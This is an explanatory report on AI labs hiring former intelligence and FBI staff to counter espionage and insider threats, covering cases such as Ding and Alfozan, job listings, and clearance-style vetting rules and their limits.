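# Former intelligence, FBI and defense security staff in AI lab security

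## What AI labs guard and who tries to steal it

Frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some now hire people from US intelligence and law enforcement to protect their secrets from foreign spies and dishonest employees. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, that an FBI veteran runs OpenAI's corporate security, and that Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff.

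These intelligence veterans bring methods that governments developed to protect classified information. They check people before and after hiring, limit what each person can access, look for signs that someone is stealing, and investigate suspects. A company can imitate much of this, but it cannot get a wiretap warrant, search government files on an applicant, or grant a security clearance (a government's decision that a person may see classified information). How well the methods suit a lab depends on what the lab could lose and who is trying to steal it.

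### What a thief would want

The best-known target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model without paying to train it, or retrain it to answer requests that the lab taught it to refuse. A large model's files take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. This helps defenders, because a transfer of that size takes time and leaves traces on a network, and few employees ever need to make one. RAND, an American research institute, built its scale of five security levels around protecting the weights.

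Training methods are harder to guard. A lab learns through expensive experiments which data to use, which changes to a model's design help, and which promising ideas fail. A rival with its own chips could use that knowledge to skip the failures. Much of it fits on a page or in somebody's head, so limits on file transfers won't stop it from leaking.

AI labs guard their source code, which includes the software that keeps thousands of chips working on one training run. A thief could use it to build a similar system sooner, or search it for flaws that would let him break in later. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said that someone who steals a chipmaker's secrets still has to build the hardware, whereas a thief can put stolen AI code to use quickly. That is true only if the thief already has the computing power.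 Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so a country that is short of them gains less from the theft.

Labs also guard their plans, including release dates, the abilities of models not yet seen outside the lab, chip orders and negotiating positions. A competitor could use them to undercut a deal, and a government could use them to decide what to restrict or subsidize. Executives often discuss plans before they are written down, and speak more freely about partners and officials than they would on paper, so a recording of a meeting can be worth more than the document that comes out of it. It can also expose third parties. In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, over a hidden recorder in an executive meeting room. His computer reportedly held audio of dozens of company meetings, including one with representatives of a foreign government.

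Information about staff is valuable in itself, because a foreign service can use it to choose whom to approach or frighten. Quinn (2026), in *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*, reports that a Russian man was indicted for allegedly watching and collecting information on employees of Palantir, which sells data software to governments. Investigators believe that he acted on Moscow's instructions and wanted to intimidate staff over Palantir's support for Ukraine, which would mean that the case involved no theft of technology.

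### How this differs from cybersecurity

Ordinary cybersecurity staff protect machines by patching software, managing passwords and looking for intruders on the network. Counterintelligence is the work of finding out how foreign intelligence services try to obtain secrets, and stopping them. Its staff start with people, asking which service wants a particular secret, whom it could approach, and what offer or threat it could use.

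Attempts to steal an AI lab's secrets often involve an insider, meaning anyone with authorized access who could misuse it by choice, under pressure or by mistake. Insiders don't need to break in, because their passwords and badges already work, and downloading confidential documents may be part of their job. Organizations respond with an insider-risk program, which is the staff, rules and monitoring they use to prevent and detect harm by insiders. One part of such a program is vetting, which means checking a person's identity, history, finances and foreign ties before and during their access to secrets.

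In early 2026, a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division while he was exercising in a New York gym. She said she came from a small California town near the one where he grew up, and that she also loved climbing. He turned down an invitation to dinner, but the next day he ran into her again near his hotel. The coincidences bothered him, so he told Google's security team, which later told him she was very probably a spy. The New York Times described the episode in December 2026, and the details here come from an Italian summary, Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*.

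No alarm on Google's computers could have caught this, because nothing had happened on them. The defense depended on an employee who noticed something odd and was willing to tell a team about it. The evidence was also weak, as it tends to be in this field. Google's own staff said "very probably", and there is no public sign that a court or an outside investigator has tested their conclusion.

### Volunteers, recruits and plants

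Some insiders decide on their own to steal, out of greed, ambition, resentment or conviction, and look for a buyer or a use for what they take. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI secrets, was one of them by the prosecution's account. The Wire China quotes a prosecutor as saying that Ding "wanted more in his career than what he had".

Others have no such intention until an outsider approaches or threatens them. A foreign intelligence service may recruit an employee through friendship, a paid consultancy or a romance, or coerce one by threatening relatives within its reach. In March 2024, Axios listed among the risks to AI companies employees whose authoritarian home countries had pressured them into spying. Anthropic raised the same possibility in the securities filing before its stock market listing in November 2026. Constantin notes that the company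 named both competitors and state-backed actors among those who might pressure its staff.

Finally, a plant already works for someone else when applying for the job. Anthropic told investors in the same filing that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it and that it expected more of them. This is stronger evidence than the usual hypothetical warning because the company is reporting something that has happened and is accountable to investors for false statements. But a false name does not prove espionage, since some applicants lie about who they are only to draw a salary.

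The distinction matters because the defenses differ. A good identity check may stop a plant but won't stop a volunteer, who had nothing to hide when he was hired. Teaching staff to recognize a recruitment attempt helps someone a stranger is courting, as it seems to have helped the engineer in the gym, but it won't stop someone who has already decided to steal. Limiting what each person can access reduces the damage in every case, including when an honest employee makes a mistake.

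People also move between these groups. A man who steals to found his own company may later offer what he took to a government, which is roughly what prosecutors said Ding did.

### How the concern grew

OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) both began as research organizations with no product to sell. Their secrets became valuable much faster than their security habits could change.

In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions in an online forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public, reasoning that no customer or partner data had been stolen, or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The breach became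 public in July 2024, when Cade Metz reported it in The New York Times. It is still one of the few documented thefts from inside a frontier lab, and limits on file size would not protect the kind of information taken, which was conversation about methods.

Later in 2023, the intelligence chiefs of the Five Eyes (the alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) made a joint public appearance at Stanford University to warn technology companies that authoritarian states were after their innovations. According to Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?*, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service MI5, told the audience that geopolitics is interested in people at the cutting edge of technology even if they are not interested in it.

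The warnings grew more specific in March 2024, after the Justice Department indicted Ding. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official for AI, told Axios that he expected spies to target leading AI firms over the next five years, as they had targeted leading semiconductor firms over the previous five. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, said large developers such as Google and Microsoft had paid for counter-espionage programs for years, but some of the smaller companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all". Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubted that any company could guard against every insider without keeping its staff on camera at all times. All three were reasoning from other industries and from what they had seen as advisers, not reporting a new theft. Carlin's warning about unprepared smaller companies has held up well since.

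### Who is spying, and how anyone knows

The broadest public account is the New York Times investigation of December 2, 2026, which drew on court records and interviews with more than 20 security experts, company employees and former law enforcement officials. According to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), its main finding is that foreign spies from Russia and Persian Gulf states, as well as China, are targeting the leading AI companies more often and more aggressively, and that corporate competitors are doing some of the spying too.

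The evidence behind that list is strongest for China, because the Justice Department won a conviction of Ding for economic espionage and theft of confidential AI technology. For Russia, there is only an accusation, in the Palantir indictment. There is almost no public evidence for the Gulf states. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen, but he has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say they have no evidence that he acted for any foreign government.

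Some of the more striking claims come from a single source. A member of Google's security team told the Times that suspected "honey traps", which use romance or seduction to get at secrets, had nearly doubled in a year, with many aimed at the AI division. The increase is hard to interpret without the starting number, and a team that has just taught employees to report odd encounters will also hear about more of them. Vendors are less direct sources. The chief executive of Strider, a firm that sells companies intelligence about state-backed threats, says that foreign services now target big technology companies the way they target countries. He may well be right, but his firm has a commercial interest in the claim.

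Government officials know more than they publish, and outsiders cannot check most of what they say. Antena 3's *Cum face China rost de cipurile AI interzise de SUA* summarizes another Times report, in which unnamed Western and Asian officials describe a campaign by China's Ministry of State Security, its main spy agency, to help Chinese companies obtain banned AI chips, partly by smuggling. They say the campaign has run for at least two years under a team that reports directly to the minister, Chen Yixin. In April 2026, Chen called in a Communist Party journal for a deeper "struggle against blockades" and an end to foreign chokeholds on critical technology. His statement supports the officials' claim about motive, but the alleged campaign concerns chips and is not evidence of theft from a lab.

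The Nvidia case is less clear. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. According to GeekWeek's *Odkrycia naukowe jako broń. Szpiedzy od wieków polują na wynalazki*, US intelligence reports describe regular contact between her and an officer of the Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 to autumn 2026, but the evidence that congressional staff saw left doubts about whether a foreign service was directing events. Three House committee chairmen called her a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset, wording that relies on press reports. Jensen Huang has told House leaders that he does not believe she was a spy, and China's foreign ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated".

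The only regular statistics come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that oversees security at government contractors. ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026) gives the latest figures, for fiscal year 2025. Contractors filed more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts, and the agency identified about 2,900 of these as attempts by foreign entities to get sensitive information or technology. East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 48 percent of the reporting and the Near East for 19 percent.

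Contractors had filed about 32,000 reports a year earlier, so the total fell by almost a third, while the number of incidents rose by about 7 percent. The agency therefore kept roughly one report in eight, up from one in twelve. Contractors may have filed fewer irrelevant reports, or the agency may have changed how it sorts what it receives. Neither count measures how much spying took place.

The figures cover "cleared" companies and universities, which the government has approved to handle classified information, so they include an AI lab's experience only if the lab has that approval. AI-enabled software was among the targets, but the three most common were electronics, aeronautics, and a catch-all category of services and other products.

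The methods apply better to AI labs. The most frequent, at 28 percent of incidents, was exploiting experts through consultancies, peer reviews and conference invitations. In the previous edition, the most frequent method was submitting résumés, and DCSA (2026) described a shift at the time from purely technical attacks toward tactics aimed at people. AI researchers receive such invitations and résumés all the time, and nearly all of them are innocent.

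No court, government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. Ding took files about Google's data centers, and the 2023 hacker took discussions. Some developers have been accused of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Distillation requires only access to the product and doesn't involve taking the weights.

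This offers little reassurance, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. A lab that does notice has reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year about a much smaller loss. Even the Financial Times account of the labs' defenses relied on anonymous sources and brief company statements.

The public learns the details of theft cases mainly through prosecutions, which may become rarer. The Trump administration has disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint Justice and Commerce Department effort that had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024. The White House rejects the criticism and points to a 42 percent rise in counterintelligence arrests in 2025, but those arrests cover far more than technology theft.

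## Hiring from the intelligence agencies

The best-known intelligence veterans at AI labs do the least day-to-day security work. A retired general on a company's board can question its executives and reassure officials in Washington, but he does not read access logs or interview suspects. Less famous people do that work, and at OpenAI several of them came from the FBI.

### Directors and advisers

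Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after he retired from the Army. According to Fortune (2024), President Trump picked him in 2018 to lead both the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. He kept both posts under President Biden. OpenAI (2024) said he would also join the board's Safety and Security Committee, which advises the full board on critical safety and security decisions. A member of the committee can push for a larger security budget or ask why a known weakness hasn't been fixed, but doesn't run investigations.

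OpenAI gave two main reasons for choosing him. It wanted to protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customers' data against increasingly sophisticated attacks, and it wanted advice on how AI could help hospitals, schools and banks detect attacks on their own systems. Both reasons concern hacking, and the company did not mention foreign intelligence services recruiting its employees.

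The appointment drew immediate criticism from people who saw it as a tie to state surveillance. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, called it "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth". Critics feared that a company with a former NSA director on its board would be more willing to share with the agency what people tell chatbots about their health, work and marriages.

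They had some grounds for suspicion. Under Nakasone, the NSA bought records of Americans' internet traffic from commercial data sellers without a warrant, as he confirmed in a letter that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024. The same month, OpenAI removed a ban on military use from its terms, and heise online's *From Palantir to OpenAI* notes that the company later worked with the Pentagon on several projects. But no public evidence shows that Nakasone has passed user data to anyone, and the government could already demand such data from OpenAI through the courts. The appointment is stronger evidence that OpenAI wants to be trusted in Washington than that it has a secret channel to the NSA.

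Anthropic's best-known intelligence veterans are outside advisers. David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director, sit on a national security advisory council that the company launched in August 2025. *Help wanted*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in November 2026, lists both men among the prominent figures AI companies have brought in as they try to protect themselves from spies.

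According to ExecutiveBiz's *Anthropic Forms Advisory Council*, the council's stated purpose is to help Anthropic find uses for its models in the US and allied governments, expand partnerships with the public sector and develop industry standards. The other nine members include two former senators, a former acting defense secretary and two former heads of the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Cohen and Luber could advise Anthropic on foreign spies if asked, but their council seats give them no part in running the company's defenses.

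### Who runs daily protection

Aristedes Mahairas has held an operational job at OpenAI, global head of corporate security, since August 2025. He had previously spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. In a job advertisement, *Corporate Security Operations Manager, Mountain View*, OpenAI describes the corporate security team as responsible for protecting employees and executives and for physical security at offices and events. The team would therefore deal with problems such as a recorder hidden behind a television.

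Mahairas was not the first FBI veteran in the department. *Patrick G*, an entry in The Org, an online directory of company staff, describes a vice-president of corporate security who joined OpenAI in 2023 after more than 20 years as an FBI supervisory agent and later security jobs at LinkedIn and Twitter. The Org's *Mark J* describes a director of corporate security at OpenAI who had also been an FBI supervisory agent and worked at Twitter. Technology companies were therefore hiring former FBI agents well before the spy cases of 2026, to deal with threats to staff and other crises as well as espionage. The FBI also pursues fraudsters, gangs and kidnappers, so a long career there does not necessarily bring experience with foreign intelligence services.

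Matt Knight, who led security, IT and privacy as OpenAI's head of security, had co-founded a cybersecurity research startup, according to SANS Institute's *Matt Knight*. In October 2024 Dane Stuckey joined him as chief information security officer, the executive responsible for defending a company's systems and data. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* says he had spent more than ten years in senior security roles at Palantir. Palantir sells software to intelligence agencies, but heise online traces Stuckey's experience with government to the company's contracts and mentions no agency career, so he does not belong on a list of former intelligence staff without better evidence.

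In November 2026, the Financial Times reported less senior hires, from the CIA at OpenAI and for "internal risk" roles at Anthropic, which are harder to check. According to Constantin, the newspaper relied on one unnamed person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI replied that it takes protecting its technology, data and people seriously, and Anthropic said that it vets staff strictly and monitors insider risk. Neither reply confirms where the recruits came from. The report is plausible, since both companies advertise for such experience, but an outsider cannot tell how many former CIA officers OpenAI hired.

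NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reports that in March 2025 Anthropic said it would build an in-house security team and create a risk council of executives. It wanted people who knew how to respond to break-ins and to "advanced persistent threats", the industry's name for skilled and usually state-backed hackers who stay inside a network for months. It also planned to search its offices for bugs, a routine practice at intelligence agencies that is unusual at a startup.

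Press coverage in 2026 named veterans mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI do not necessarily employ fewer. Google and Microsoft have paid for counter-espionage programs for years, so hiring another former agent is not very newsworthy.

### What the labs ask of investigators

The labs' job advertisements describe the work of investigators, who rank below the department heads. OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026) is for someone to lead cases that can run for months and involve employees, outsiders or suppliers. The investigator looks for threats that nobody has reported, gathers evidence from computer logs, seized or returned devices, interviews and public sources, and works with law enforcement when a case requires it.

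OpenAI asks for at least eight years of investigative experience, which can be in counterintelligence or several other fields. Applicants must also have expert knowledge of security software and be able to write complex database queries, so a former CIA officer who spent twenty years recruiting agents abroad without doing technical work would not qualify. They also need a security clearance, or must be willing and eligible to get one, which in practice limits the job to US citizens.

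Anthropic's job listing for an *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* includes interviewing employees about sensitive matters, dealing with outside threats against staff and training colleagues. The investigator also analyzes records from software that monitors for confidential files leaving the company and for unusual user behavior. Anthropic expects investigators to use Claude, its AI model, to speed up this analysis. Government or defense experience is a plus but not required.

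A later version of the job, Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* from August 2026, asked for less experience at the same salary. Anthropic wanted five to eight years of experience, down from at least eight, and three to five years of investigative interviewing, down from at least five. It added one or two years in the private sector and asked for people equally comfortable with log data and sensitive interviews. Anthropic did not explain the changes, but they fit a shortage of candidates and a preference for people who have already left government and learned how a company works.

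Other posts cover these duties separately. OpenAI has advertised for security engineers to write and adjust the rules that automatically flag insiders, and then to give investigators technical evidence. Its *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC* post was for someone to build secure facilities for work with government partners and oversee the staff checks that the government requires. That job is probably the closest match to a veteran's old one, because officials set the rules. But its purpose is to protect the government's secrets, so it protects OpenAI's research only where the two overlap.

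The pay is high by government standards, since the ordinary federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000. OpenAI offered its senior investigator between $230,400 and $500,000, and Anthropic offered between $245,000 and $305,000. OpenAI's *Head of Operations, Corporate Security* lists $325,000 for a more senior manager. These figures fit the range of about $200,000 to $500,000 that The Straits Times gives for most such jobs. Kathy Lavinder, who runs a recruitment firm for security staff, told Reuters that top security chiefs at large companies in general can earn between $1 million and $4 million a year, depending on stock awards. Neither lab has published what its own chief earns.

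Revelio Labs, a company that tracks hiring, calls counterintelligence recruitment at frontier labs a new phenomenon. According to its counts, reported in CzechCrunch's *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence*, Anthropic hired 9 people into such positions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI's number rose from 9 to 22 over a period the article doesn't specify, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026.

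The count depends on which jobs Revelio classifies as counterintelligence. If a company gives a more explicit title to a kind of investigator it already hired, it will appear to have started hiring for counterintelligence. The labs also grew quickly in these years, so some of the increase would have happened without any new worry about spies. The 33 people in counterintelligence jobs are not necessarily all former intelligence officers, since Anthropic treats government experience as optional. Still, the rise at Anthropic is steep enough that new titles probably do not explain all of it.

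### An older program at ASML

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and foreign governments wanted its secrets long before they wanted those of AI labs. The Straits Times reports that ASML has responded by setting up an Intelligence Fusion Centre and, in 2024, hiring Sebastian Reyn, a former deputy director of Dutch military intelligence. Its security workforce has grown rapidly over the last decade, according to company filings. In late 2026 it was advertising for an intelligence officer in Taiwan, where its largest customer makes chips for Nvidia, to look for espionage, sabotage and terrorism by insiders. Applicants needed at least ten years in counterintelligence.

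ASML wanted a specialist for this job, based abroad near the customer's factories, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic accept several kinds of investigator. Labs are similarly vulnerable wherever other companies run their models or build their data centers, but the OpenAI and Anthropic investigator posts are all in American cities.

ASML's experience is no guarantee of safety. In its 2022 annual report, the company disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. In 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to Russia. ASML survived both losses, partly because a thief would still have to make the many thousands of parts in its machines. Model weights do not have this protection once they are copied.

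### What a veteran brings and leaves behind

Veterans mainly bring knowledge of how foreign intelligence services approach people. CzechCrunch reports that Eric O'Neill, a former FBI operative, said these approaches rarely start with a request for company secrets. They are more likely to start with a conversation at a conference, a drink or a match on a dating app, and a friendship that develops unusually fast is a warning sign.

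OpenAI has used this kind of knowledge in staff training. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, one training scenario involved a stranger who kept appearing at a San Francisco playground with a child, befriended an OpenAI employee who was there as a parent, and asked about work. Anyone who has run agents abroad would recognize this approach, which a network engineer would be unlikely to think of.

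Interviewing skills also transfer well. A suspicious download may have an innocent explanation, and the investigator has to find out whether it does without frightening an honest employee or alerting a guilty one. FBI agents do this throughout their careers. But lying to an FBI agent during an investigation can be a federal crime, while an employee can walk out of a corporate interview and usually risks only their job by lying in it.

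Former staff lose their legal powers and their access to classified files when they leave government. An active clearance does not restore that access, because it lets its holder see only what a particular government job requires, and it lapses unless a new employer with classified work takes it over. Former staff still know whom to call. An FBI field office may respond faster to a former colleague who knows what evidence it needs, but the office decides whether to open a case and how much to tell the company.

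Former intelligence staff are still bound by secrecy rules when they work at a lab. Everyone who receives a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life. A veteran who has read a classified report about a spy therefore may not describe it to colleagues at the lab, even if the same spy is now approaching them. Veterans may share general lessons about how spies recruit people, as long as they leave out classified details. The CIA and the NSA also require former staff to submit writing about their work for review before publication. The Supreme Court upheld the CIA's rule in 1980, when it let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former officer, had published without permission.

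Conflict-of-interest law also limits how former officials can use their old contacts. A former official may never represent a company before the government in a specific case he personally worked on. Senior officials must wait a year after leaving before they ask their old agency for official action on someone else's behalf. Congress has also barred generals of Nakasone's rank from lobbying the Defense Department for two years after they leave, a ban that ended for him in early 2026. These rules don't stop a former official from advising a company in private. Since 2022, many former intelligence employees have had to wait 30 months before working for a foreign government, but an American lab can hire them at once.

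Experience in counterintelligence does not guarantee loyalty either. Charles McGonigal ran counterintelligence at the FBI's New York office until 2018 and later worked for Oleg Deripaska, a Russian billionaire under US sanctions whom he had helped to investigate. A judge sentenced him to 50 months in prison in 2023. A lab that lets former agents read other employees' messages has to monitor those agents too, especially since corporate security teams have abused their position before. In 2019, eBay's security team harassed two of the company's critics.

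Many veterans also do not know how AI researchers normally work. Researchers have good reasons to move very large files between clusters of chips at odd hours and to read code from projects they do not work on. An investigator who doesn't know this will raise many false alarms, and may miss a short message that contains the one training trick a competitor lacks.

Executives may ignore the advice. Colin Reed, a former US intelligence analyst, joined the software company Salesforce in 2021 to help it manage risk. Albeu reports that he expected almost unlimited resources, but executives told him they had no interest in geopolitics and were there to sell Salesforce's services. Salesforce declined to comment. Reed now works for a company that deals in geopolitical risk, so he has a reason to tell this story. But a lab could easily do the same by hiring a veteran mainly to reassure investors and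 then ignoring the veteran's advice.

Senior people are the hardest to advise. In the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Lavinder said that "security teams don't have a veto" over what an executive does in private. Aernout Reijmer, a former ASML security chief, guessed that 90 percent of the companies he knows ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive because it sounds like a James Bond film. In the year Nvidia made the 16 counterintelligence hires, its chief executive resigned over his relationship with an alleged spy. The board reinstated him 11 days later, citing guidance from senior US officials that his return posed no risk to national security.

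### Engineers and outside firms

A lab can put its own engineers in charge of security instead of hiring veterans, and OpenAI has done both. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, recently took over a project to secure the company's internal systems. One source said that he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security work in August 2026.

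A former FBI agent would struggle to do that, because few newcomers from government could take engineers away from a product. Engineers also know which systems expose too much and can close a gap before anyone exploits it, which removes the need for an investigation. But Sottiaux is also responsible for products, and the two duties compete for the same people. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. An engineer whose career depends on fast releases may feel that pressure more than someone hired from government does.

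The charges against Alfozan show why a lab needs both engineers and people who understand intelligence work. A bug sweep could reveal a hidden recorder like the one in his case. But prosecutors also say he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Those searches would leave logs that engineers can collect, but someone who understands intelligence work has to recognize why an engineer's interest in an executive's travel plans might matter.

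Labs can also hire outside firms. Strider and similar firms search public records, including foreign-language papers, patents and company registers, for links between people or businesses and foreign governments. A small security team cannot easily do this in several languages. A firm with many clients may also recognize a front company that each client has seen only once. Control Risks, a consultancy that employs former CIA officer Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, teaches executives to notice when a seemingly chance meeting at a gym or coffee shop may have been arranged.

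All these firms earn more when companies are more afraid. After Alfozan's arrest, Randy Watt, whose firm SRW assesses companies' security, told Mint that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". He may be right that there are others, but the number is a guess. Several people who describe the demand for former spies also profit from it, including Lavinder, Marinis-Yaqub and Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm.

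Strider's product needs the same caution. A public record can show that a researcher once studied at a university with military ties or shared a paper with someone who works for a foreign state. Thousands of honest scientists have such links, and a firm that charges for finding them has little reason to play them down. The lab still needs someone on its own staff who can judge whether a link matters and tell the vendor when it doesn't.

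## Vetting applicants and employees

US officials deciding whether to grant a security clearance follow written rules for judging whether an applicant's foreign ties are a security risk. A lab can use the same forms and criteria, which are public, but it lacks the files and powers that officials use to check an applicant's answers.

### The questionnaire and the investigation

To apply for a clearance, a person needs an agency or contractor to sponsor them for a job that involves classified information. The applicant then completes Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison.

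A lab can ask many of the same questions and fire an employee who lied in answering them. It can't threaten anyone with prison, and federal disability law bars it from asking about mental health until it has made a job offer.

Collecting answers to vetting questions also creates a risk. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people, and US officials blamed China. If a lab keeps records of its researchers' debts and relatives abroad in one database, anyone who steals it could use it to choose whom to bribe or threaten.

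Investigators then check the answers. The DCSA carries out most federal background investigations and also oversees contractors' security. Its staff search FBI files, other agencies' records, court records and credit reports. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant, former colleagues and neighbors, and ask them to name others who know the applicant.

A lab can pay a background-check firm to confirm degrees and past jobs and to search court records, and it can interview references itself. But it can't search the FBI's criminal database or ask the CIA what it knows about someone. Checking people who have lived abroad is even harder, because the lab depends on foreign universities and employers to answer honestly.

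Congress has given a few private industries access to the FBI's criminal records. Nuclear power plants, for example, must submit workers' fingerprints for an FBI check before allowing those workers into sensitive areas unescorted. A similar law would help AI labs find applicants with hidden convictions. It would be less useful for catching applicants sent by a foreign intelligence service, which can choose somebody with a clean record.

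### How officials weigh foreign ties and money

Officials use Security Executive Agent Directive 4, in force since June 2017, to judge what the investigators find. Its 13 guidelines cover subjects from drug use to the misuse of computers. Each guideline explains why its subject matters, then lists facts that raise or ease concern. Officials must consider the whole person and settle any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

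The guideline on foreign influence is about pressure and divided loyalty. If an applicant's parents live in China, officials ask how close the family is, how the Chinese government treats people in the parents' position, and whether the applicant might have to choose between the parents and the United States. Long-standing ties to America count in the applicant's favor, as does having only casual and rare contact with foreigners.

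The guideline on foreign preference covers actions that favor another country over the United States, such as hiding a foreign passport or working for a foreign government without reporting it. A second citizenship isn't disqualifying by itself.

Vetting covers finances because people in debt may be easier to bribe, and unexplained wealth may mean that somebody is already paying them. Officials can excuse debts caused by illness or job loss if the applicant has dealt with them responsibly. The CIA missed an obvious sign of unexplained wealth in Aldrich Ames, an officer who sold secrets to Moscow. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house in 1989 and said his wife's family was rich. The FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

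These criteria are probably the easiest part of the system for a lab to copy. Their most useful feature is the lists of mitigating facts, which require an investigator to assess whether a relative abroad poses a risk instead of treating the relative as evidence of disloyalty.

Two of the guidelines need changes, though. A company that employs Canadians and Germans has no good reason to demand that they prefer the United States to their own countries. It can instead ask whether they would protect its secrets from their own governments. Unexplained wealth is also hard to notice among AI researchers, many of whom hold company shares worth millions of dollars.

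### Checks after approval and the right to appeal

The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five or ten years, so a new debt or foreign friend could go unnoticed for years. It has largely replaced those reviews with continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial, terrorism and other records and alert officials when something new appears. People with clearances must also report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts.

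A lab can require the same reports from its staff. It can also buy alerts about arrests and lawsuits, and repeat credit checks with an employee's permission. California limits employers' use of credit reports but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets, which would cover many AI researchers. No vendor can sell the lab access to the government's terrorism files or border records.

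Continuous vetting also misses some risks, and collecting more data won't change that. A researcher who takes a paid consultancy from a foreign front company may commit no crime, have no debts and appear in no court records.

When officials intend to refuse or revoke a clearance, they must give the person written reasons in as much detail as national security allows. The person can ask for the documents behind the decision, hire a lawyer, reply and appeal. Contractors' employees can usually argue their case before an administrative judge, and the Defense Department publishes many of those decisions with the names removed. Courts rarely overturn the result, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance.

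American employers can mostly reject or dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. A lab could still voluntarily give its staff the main protections by telling them what the concern is and letting someone outside the security team review the decision. This would be a small burden compared with wrongly losing a researcher, and it would also help the lab notice when its investigators keep making the same mistake.

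### Why clearances cannot solve the problem

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, generally reserves security clearances for US citizens. Permanent residents are ineligible, however long they have lived in America. The order requires evidence of loyalty to the United States, and a citizen of another country may owe duties to that country's government. Investigators also struggle to check records and interview witnesses abroad.

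As an exception, foreigners with rare skills that an agency needs can get limited access to particular information. The United States must be allowed to share that information with their home country, and it cannot be Top Secret.

Citizenship is distinct from national origin. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025), a nominee for a government post noted that the same executive order forbids discrimination by race, religion or national origin in clearance decisions. An American citizen born in China can therefore get a clearance that is closed to a Chinese citizen, even one who has lived in California for twenty years.

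A lab that required everyone to have a security clearance would lose much of its research staff. Even its American employees couldn't get one just to work on model weights, because the government grants clearances for access to classified information, and a company's commercial secrets are not classified.

### California's disclosure law

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background checks. According to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Khawam and Schnabel, an employer that buys a background report from an outside firm must tell the applicant in writing about the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and offer a copy of the report.

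Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, wants Congress to override this law. He co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) said the law in effect prevents checks for foreign influence, because "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He asked Congress to give technology companies federal authority to run these checks on their employees.

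His concern is reasonable because a plant who reads the report might learn that an old company registration gave him away, and his employer abroad could then invent a better background for the next applicant. The report might also reveal which foreign organizations the lab is watching.

But an applicant who never sees the report can't correct it. Many people have Chinese names that are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet, so a firm could easily attribute a stranger's military research to an applicant. If several labs buy reports from that firm, one error could lead all of them to reject the same researcher, and neither the researcher nor the labs would know about the mistake.

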